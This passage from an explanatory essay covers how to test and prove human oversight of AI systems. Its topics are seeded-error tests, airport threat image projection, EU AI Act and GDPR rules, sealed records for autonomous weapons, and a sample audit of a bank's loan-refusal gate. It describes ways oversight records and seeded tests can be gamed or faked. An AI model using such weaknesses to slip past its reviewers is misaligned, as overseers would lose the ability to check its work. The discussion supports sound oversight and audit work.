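The company has to choose the number of seeded errors and the number of permitted misses in advance. If it keeps testing until it gets a run with no misses, the 95% confidence no longer holds. A strict test also fails many good reviewers. Someone who catches 99% of errors has only a 55% chance of catching all 59 seeded errors.

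Few reviewers will come close to these standards. If the manager catches 35 of 59 errors, her true rate could plausibly be from about 47% to 71%. That range is wide, but it would still rule out a claim that she catches nine errors in ten.

The calculation assumes that the results are independent. Ten seeds that use the same trick are closer to one test than to ten, because a manager who has spotted the first will look for the rest. The calculation also assumes that the seeds represent the errors that matter. Catching 59 changed account numbers doesn't show that the manager would catch duplicate invoices. To support the 95% claim separately for four types of error, the company would need 236 seeds, which would take almost six months at two a day.

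Testing takes longest where human review matters most, because those approvals are often infrequent. A manager who approves five large wires a week would see one seeded wire every 20 weeks at a 1% rate, and 59 of them would take more than 22 years. The company could seed far more heavily, run practice sessions, or pool the results of several approvers. However, approvers know they are being tested in practice sessions, and pooled results can hide one person who approves everything.

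### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airports have used seeded errors on a large scale for years. In a method called threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, says the principle predates airport screening, citing the psychologist Broadbent's 1964 remarks about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

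The screener presses a button when she suspects a threat. Hofer and Schwaninger describe three kinds of feedback in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. The software notifies her when she has found a projected image, missed one, or raised an alarm on a bag without one. A bag without a projected image might still contain a real threat, so somebody has to search it after an alarm.

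*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the fake threats projected onto X-ray images of bags. Earlier studies had reported rates of about 80% and 90%. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum rate to retrain and pass an image test before they return to work. An approval log could not support such a rule, because it doesn't show which threats a screener missed.

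The data can also show when people tire. CASRA (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation security research centre, describes a study in which screeners' hit rate dropped by 2% after ten minutes when their workload was high, then fell increasingly fast. A company could likewise use its seeded errors to decide how long a shift of approvals should last.

It is less certain whether the projected threats help screeners find real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that hadn't. They also note that performance data from the American system are classified, so outsiders can't check how well it works.

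A good score on projected threats is also weak evidence that the absolute risk of a miss is low. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners, against 10% to 20% for the projected images. The figures come from different tests, so the gap doesn't measure how much projected images overstate screeners' performance. But a company should be wary of presenting its catch rate on seeded errors as its catch rate on fraud.

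### Why people miss rare mistakes

Mackworth's observers got worse as the session went on. People also miss a larger share of targets simply because targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Other researchers have since found the effect in searches for road hazards, weapons in luggage and signs of cancer in mammograms.

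Researchers still dispute why people miss rare targets. One explanation is that people who rarely find a target become biased against reporting one, or stop looking sooner. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead blame drifting attention. Either way, if one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, the finance manager is probably worse at spotting it than a test full of fraudulent payments would suggest.

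Seeding makes mistakes more common. If one real payment in a thousand is wrong and the company adds ten seeded errors per thousand, the manager sees 11 bad payments instead of one. This may make her more alert, which is good for safety, but she may then catch a smaller share of errors when the seeding stops. A company that tests its supervisors for one month a year therefore can't assume that they do as well in the other eleven.

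Becker and colleagues measured the effect in the laboratory by having students search for a rare letter among similar shapes. In some blocks, the researchers added extra trials that always contained a target. In the fourth experiment, with 81 participants, the extra trials raised the hit rate on the ordinary trials from 68.7% to 74.4% without increasing false alarms. Earlier remedies had mostly failed, including one that used eye tracking to show people which parts of the display they hadn't looked at.

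The gain was modest and selective. In another experiment, students looked for two letters, but only one of them ever appeared in some students' extra trials. Those students got no better at detecting the other letter. Eye tracking in a further experiment explained this by showing that participants looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had met most often in the extra trials. If this carries over to payments, seeding changed account numbers will help the manager spot such changes but not duplicate invoices.

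*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that seeding test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. A company that can afford two independent reviewers may therefore catch few additional mistakes by seeding, but it would still need some way to measure how well the reviewers do.

### Trials with AI's mistakes

Researchers have started to run such tests on people who check AI output. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-written replies to patients, some with planted errors. The physicians missed two thirds of the faulty replies on average, according to PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

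*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied how people check the work of an agent that operates a computer. When participants reviewed the usual long list of the agent's steps, they missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A company that only asked its reviewers how they liked the display would have judged it a success without measuring whether it made them more accurate.

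Most of this evidence comes from outside real workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes the field as split between conceptual work and controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. Airports remain the best example of seeding in daily use.

Companies that use software as the reviewer can test it the same way, and far more cheaply. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewers. The best caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, because they missed partly different errors. The seven that none of them caught were all omissions, in which Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He did not measure false alarms, so a system might have scored well by flagging everything.

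*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on drafts of financial figures, some with one seeded wrong number. When the reviewer could look up only one line of a company's accounts, it caught about a third of the errors. With nine lookups it caught all of them. In this simple task, the reviewer missed errors only in figures it hadn't checked. The experiment is not direct evidence about people, but it suggests an easy way to improve any seeded test, which is to record which documents the reviewer opened. If the manager missed a changed account number without opening last year's invoice, she needs a reason or more time to open it. If she opened the invoice and still missed the change, the miss had some other cause.

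Human and AI reviewers may miss different kinds of mistakes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI judges of clinical notes were particularly poor at noticing omissions. The physicians in Biro's study caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, between a quarter and a third of each. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is tentative. Still, a company shouldn't assume that seeded errors that work well for testing its software will also reveal where its people fail.

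### How a good score can mislead

Seeded errors may look artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected threat images from their airport. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, for example because the threat seemed to pass through another object or because no terrorist would leave a gun in plain view on top of a small purse. They judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the threat was projected onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it was inside a bag. Unrealistic images should be easier to spot, so the researchers think the hit rate probably overstates how well screeners detect real threats. The hit rate is still useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on projected threats also do better in a separate certification test.

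Reviewers may also recognize a seeded invoice because it lacks the usual email from the supplier or has a reference number out of sequence. The company can check for this by asking a colleague to sort a mixture of seeded errors and past real ones. If the colleague does clearly better than chance, a reviewer could learn to tell them apart too. For some airports, Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest combining the threat and the bag in advance and checking the result. This would suit invoices better than luggage, because invoice reviewers, unlike screeners who can see the real suitcase, have no physical object to compare with the image on the screen.

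Reviewers may also learn the test without meaning to cheat. They talk to each other, and a limited stock of seeded errors soon becomes familiar. A manager who has learned that every test involves a changed account number may check that line and approve the rest unread. Her score would rise even though she was checking less. Adding new errors and varying their types makes this harder. If her score suddenly improves on familiar errors but not on new ones, that suggests she has learned the test.

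Some errors can't be planted to test a supervisor because people disagree about the right answer. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that fairness has several definitions that cannot all hold at once. A company can plant a wrong account number in a payment and expect every competent reviewer to object, but it can't as easily do the same with an unfair rejection in a pile of job applications.

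The hardest errors to test for are those nobody has imagined. An agent may make a mistake unlike any found in earlier invoices, frauds or audits, and a perfect score on known types of error gives little assurance that the manager would catch it. The experiment with two letters suggests that seeding known errors won't make the manager more alert to new ones either. The company can look for such failures by having someone recheck a random sample of approved payments in depth. This is slow, because only about 0.4% of the payments the careful reviewer approves are wrong, so finding ten of her misses would take some 2,400 thorough rechecks. But those ten would be the best seeds for the next round, because they are real mistakes that a careful person missed.

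## Judging a claim of oversight from outside: law, records and audit

The finance manager's company can measure how many planted mistakes she catches. A regulator, a court or the supplier's bank sees only what the company hands over, unless a law requires the company to keep certain records and produce them. EU law requires this for some AI systems, but probably not for hers. The AI Act's oversight rules cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and paying suppliers isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

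### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable its overseers, as far as appropriate, to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
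- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- stop it, so that it halts in a safe state.

Everything on this list concerns what an overseer is able to do. A lender's system could arguably comply even if nobody had used its override button all year. Compliance with Article 14 is therefore poor evidence that anyone oversaw a particular loan. The standard is also vague. Langer and colleagues point out that it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective", or when overseers sufficiently understand a system's limits.

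The Act's only real requirement for human approval before action covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd against a list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check if they consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a wrong match can do some of its worst damage.

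These systems are also the only ones whose logs must identify the people who did the checking, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs don't have to record what those people saw, how long they looked, or whether the second person already knew the first one's answer. A log that meets only the minimum can therefore show that two people took part, but not that they checked separately. For other high-risk systems, the logs must help trace risks and monitor how the system works.

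Deployers, the organisations that use a system, also have duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's logs for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If someone's application is rejected in January and they complain in September, the company may already have lawfully deleted the logs. Banks must keep the logs with their other regulatory records.

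None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, which include credit assessment according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, so a loan system launched in November 2027 might never have to comply. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

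Guidance is incomplete too. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover which systems count as high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that human involvement does not affect classification under the drafts, so a company can't avoid the high-risk rules by adding a human approver. The Act also calls for guidelines on the oversight, logging and deployer duties, which the Commission does not appear to have published yet.

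According to DIN's summary, the draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is mainly for organisations that place systems on the market or put them into service. So a bank that buys its loan system may find less in it about proving what its own staff did. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that two logging standards were further along in June 2026, but neither was final.

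For the systems it supervises, the EU's AI Office will be able to enter business premises, copy records, question staff, demand access to the AI system and appoint outside auditors. But these powers are of limited use if the company never recorded what its reviewers saw.

### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. There are exceptions, such as when a contract requires an automated decision, but even then the person can generally demand human intervention and contest the result.

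A company can therefore avoid Article 22 by showing that a human took part in the decision, which gives it a reason to overstate that person's role. European data protection authorities have said that a token gesture is not enough and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop, but consider the oversight in Article 14 a different kind of role. A loan officer whose signature is required may satisfy Article 22 without providing the oversight that Article 14 is meant to secure.

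In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU made it harder to overstate the human role in a decision with its ruling in *SCHUFA* (Case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that lenders used in deciding whether to grant loans. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. This can be true even when a person makes the final decision, if that person nearly always follows the score. How often loan officers depart from the score is therefore now relevant in court, although that rate alone doesn't show whether they reviewed applications carefully.

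In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions that treat a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Earlier guidance on AI from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, explains the idea well. Under that guidance, reviewers should take an active part, weigh the recommendation against all the available information, and have the authority and competence to override the recommendation.

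| Rule | What it requires | Capacity or evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system | Capacity |
| AI Act, Article 14, biometric identification | Confirmation by two people before anyone acts | Actual oversight of each match |
| AI Act, Article 12, biometric identification | A log of who confirmed the match | Evidence that named people took part |
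| AI Act, Article 26 | Competent, authorised overseers, and logs kept for six months | Capacity, plus evidence of what the system did |
| GDPR, Article 22, and its British successor | Real human involvement, or an exception with safeguards | Actual involvement, which the company must be able to demonstrate |

The duty to demonstrate involvement comes from the GDPR's general principle of accountability, which leaves the form of the proof to the company.

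### Sealed records of an attack

The same difficulty is greater in arms control, because the organisation under suspicion is a state with military secrets. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed a way to check that a human rather than a computer decided on each attack. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons.

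Inspecting the weapons in advance would achieve little. The same drone can attack under remote control or on its own, and the difference may be a single setting in its software. No army would let foreigners read that software, and it could load a different version after they left. Gubrud and Altmann therefore suggest checking afterwards:

1. The operator and the responsible commander each hold a physical key with an identity code, and the weapon doesn't work without these codes. The same person may fill both roles.
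2. The console records what the operator sees, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The stretch up to and including the order to attack is the main record, and the state keeps it.
3. A "glass box", a device whose design is public, stores a hash of the record and the time of the command.
4. The console sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which also notes when the weapon fires.
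5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check the boxes, and take copies of the hashes. The organisation stores them and doesn't publish them.
6. If somebody later questions an attack, the state hands over the record. The organisation hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash.

A state that edited the video after the inspectors' visit would fail the comparison. The boxes could also show that a weapon fired before anyone gave the command. Because the record includes what was on the screen, investigators could see whether the operator had a clear view of an armed man or only a square labelled "target", which an ordinary signed approval would not show. Gubrud and Altmann want commanders to be able to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment.

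Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, suggests choosing attacks for inspection at random or because something looks suspicious, such as reactions too fast for a human or a swarm that would have needed an implausible number of operators. Random checks can be effective even when they cover few attacks. If 20 of a state's 1,000 attacks were autonomous and inspectors examined 100, they would have an 88% chance of picking at least one of the 20, though they would still have to recognise it as autonomous.

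A hash is weak evidence of oversight because it shows only that nobody has changed a record since the hash was made. A state could film a soldier at a console pretending to choose a target, then hash the film. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a command came from a particular person. A state could also keep some weapons off the register. An operator who presses "fire" two seconds after every suggestion from the computer would produce flawless records, though investigators might notice the pattern if they watched video of several decisions in a row.

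Secrecy limits the scheme in other ways. Live monitoring could help an enemy, so Altmann expects the organisation to wait months before it asks for a record, though probably not much more than a year. If the whole record has a single hash, inspectors must see all of it to verify any part. The state could instead hash the record in pieces, as in a tamper-evident log, and then reveal the operator's screen while withholding the drone's location. The stored codes come with timestamps, so a leak would show when a force attacked and how often. Gubrud and Altmann say a leak of the codes would reveal only gibberish, which seems too optimistic.

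*Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* claimed that records, inspections and national intelligence together should be enough to deter states from cheating. That claim was premature, because in 2024 Altmann still listed cheating and countermeasures among the topics that researchers need to study systematically. He also called for tests of the glass boxes and for special rules for weapons that destroy both themselves and the second box when they attack.

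The idea has had little effect on negotiations so far, and Altmann says verification has not been prominent in the debate. A US commission on AI and national security said arms control for AI-enabled weapons was not yet technically verifiable, but wanted research into ways of verifying it. More than 100 states have called for a binding agreement, but the ten that oppose one can block talks in a forum that works by consensus. Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, says the wider debate is stuck on whether to have a treaty at all. Altmann suggests that states could adopt the records voluntarily in the meantime, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes.

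### Matching evidence to claims

A bank regulator has an easier job than a treaty inspector because she can usually demand the bank's records. She still has to decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy document | The company decided who should oversee what | Whether anyone follows it | Managers, by writing or backdating it before the audit |
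| Login record | Somebody used the supervisor's account at that time | Who it was, and whether they looked at anything | Administrators, or a colleague with the password |
| Signed approval | The supervisor's enrolled key approved this exact action | Whether she understood it, and whether the system would have waited for her | Whoever controls the list of keys, or anyone with her device and PIN |
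| Attention record | Which documents she opened and for how long | Whether she took them in | The company or vendor that runs the software, or a supervisor who leaves a file open |
| Seeded-error results | The share of certain mistakes she caught in the test period | Other mistakes and other periods | Whoever chooses the errors, warns the staff or drops bad results |
| Live inspection | The gate held and the staff coped on that day | What happens on other days | Managers who know the date and bring in extra staff |

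Companies often start with the weakest evidence of oversight, an organisational chart. Teams assume this is enough, according to an article for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The article recommends looking for a named reviewer, the limits of that person's authority, the events that should trigger intervention, and a record of what happened when the system went wrong. It adds that most mid-sized companies have a policy on keeping logs, but many can't show that the policy covers the AI system in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

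Some evidence also has to be collected when a decision is made. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a thread on a European Commission forum, Phiri (2026) gives the example of a doctor who overrode an AI recommendation six months ago. The hospital may have a record of the override but not of what was on her screen or which version of the model she was using. Royce Priem, another contributor, adds that the hospital may be unable to show that the action was still reversible when she intervened. These are opinions from practitioners, and Phiri promotes a record-keeping framework of her own, but the point about timing is sound, because a hospital cannot reconstruct what was on a screen if no software saved it.

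Even good records may not show whether a person or an AI made the judgment. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, recounts a 404 Media report that several contractors hired to grade an AI model's answers for OpenAI lost their jobs because they had used AI to do the grading. A loan officer could likewise paste each application into a chatbot and sign whatever it recommends. Her login, her signature and perhaps her eye movements would look normal. Deliberately seeded errors might expose her, but only if the chatbot also missed them.

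### Auditing a loan-approval gate

Suppose an invented bank uses an AI system to assess applications for personal loans. It tells its regulator that a qualified loan officer reviews every refusal before it takes effect. For one month with 21 working days, its evidence file contains:

- a policy that gives officers at least five minutes per refusal;
- login records for four officers, each working seven hours a day;
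- 6,000 signed refusals;
- a record of which documents the officers opened;
- the results of 40 seeded errors, of which the officers caught 34.

The file looks good, and an auditor could work through it like this:

1. **Count the refusals somewhere else.** The auditor asks the contractor that prints the bank's letters how many refusals it sent. The answer is 6,240, so 240 people received a refusal that nobody had signed. It turns out that the system closes an application automatically when a document is late, and the bank had not thought of these as refusals.
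2. **Check the order.** In 90 cases, the letter went out before the officer signed. The gate therefore can't have blocked those letters. That leaves 5,910 refusals with a signature in time, just under 95%.
3. **Work out the time available.** Four officers worked 588 hours, or almost six minutes for each signed refusal, which fits the policy. But they signed 1,800 of the refusals on the last two working days of the month. On those days they had less than two minutes each, even without a break.
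4. **Compare this with the attention record.** Officers opened the applicant's proof of income in 71% of cases on ordinary days, and in 9% on the last two days. The bank's own software produced these figures, but the bank had little reason to invent such unflattering ones.
5. **Look at how the bank chose the seeded errors.** Catching 34 of 40 is 85%, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 71% and 93%. All 40 errors were wrong income figures, and the bank planted none of them in the last two days. The results are no evidence about other mistakes or about the month-end rush.
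6. **Visit without notice at the next month-end.** The auditor submits a fictional application and watches whether the refusal waits for a signature. She has a technician try to send it without one. She also asks an officer to overturn the system's proposal, to see whether the change takes effect.
7. **Ask why the rush happens.** In private, the officers explain that they lose part of their bonus if the queue isn't empty on the last day.

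The bank's claim is false as stated. The auditor could certify the narrower claim that enrolled officers signed about 95% of refusals before the letters went out, and that on ordinary days they caught most planted errors in income figures. She should add that she found no good reason in the file to believe anyone properly reviewed the 1,800 refusals at the end of the month.

The 240 unsigned refusals look like solely automated decisions under the GDPR, so the bank would need one of the exceptions in Article 22 and a way for applicants to reach a human. For the month-end cases, it would have to argue that officers who signed after two minutes, usually without looking at the proof of income, were making more than a token gesture. Little in the file suggests that the system's designers breached Article 14 of the AI Act, since the officers could override the system. Once the Act's rules apply,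 it will matter more whether the bank gave its officers the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires.

The letter count was the auditor's most useful evidence because it came from someone with no stake in the result. The bank could make its other records more convincing by adapting an idea from Gubrud and Altmann and sending the regulator a hash of each day's records that evening. The bank could not then alter the records unnoticed before the next audit, and the regulator would see no customer data until it asked for some.

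### Who takes the blame

The officers signed the month's refusals. If an applicant sues, the bank can prove cryptographically that the decision was approved with a particular employee's key, even though the bank set the bonus that made her hurry. Better evidence of approval can therefore make it easier to blame someone who had little chance of preventing the mistake.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, after which much of the blame fell on operators whose instruments had misled them.

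The fatal crash in Tempe partly fits the pattern. Prosecutors charged the supervisor of Uber's test car with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation. Another prosecutor had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, despite its poor oversight of its supervisors. But she could have watched the road and chose not to, so she was not simply a scapegoat. Elish's argument applies more fully to a loan officer who has two minutes per case and no control over the queue.

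The usual reply is that somebody has to answer for a decision, and that without a named approver everyone can blame the machine. Gubrud and Altmann take this view of weapons, and would not let operators or commanders escape responsibility by citing the system's technical limits. They say a commander who lacks the information to judge a target must hold fire, and an operator who lacks proper control of a weapon must refuse to use it. The person is then responsible for choosing to go ahead with an inadequate system, which is a choice they really make.

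This is persuasive for people who can refuse. A commander usually has some freedom to hold fire, but a loan officer who refused to sign until she had more time might lose her job. It seems fair to hold a supervisor responsible only for what she could have noticed and stopped, and to record a second person as responsible for the rest. Gubrud and Altmann already require both an accountable operator and an accountable commander. A bank could do the same by naming the manager who sets the staffing and targets alongside the officer who signs. The approval record should also include the length of the queue and the time the officer had, because those facts may be her only defence.

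To refuse in practice, a supervisor needs the power to reject an action without anyone else's consent, and to pause the system if a problem recurs. She needs to know that a request that times out counts as a refusal, not as her failure. Her pay can't depend on how much she approves. She also needs someone outside her line of management to take disputes to.

The AI Act provides some of this. Deployers must give overseers authority and support, and must suspend a system if they have reason to think using it as instructed presents certain serious risks. The Act also extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it. But an officer who declines to sign a refusal proposed by the system isn't reporting a breach, and Article 26 contains no explicit protection against dismissal or a lost bonus. McClune complains, as an opinion rather than a finding, that the Act requires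 a human who can override the system, while the systems penalise exactly that person. An auditor can check whether a bank penalises its officers for overrides by looking at the following year's bonuses, shifts and promotions for those who overturned the most proposals.

A company can also change what happens when a manager and her supervisor disagree. If the finance manager rejects the €48,000 payment and her supervisor still wants it to go out, the payment system could require him to approve it with his own key, give a reason, and leave her rejection in the record. He might be right about the supplier, but with his own name on the approval, he might decide to phone the supplier first.
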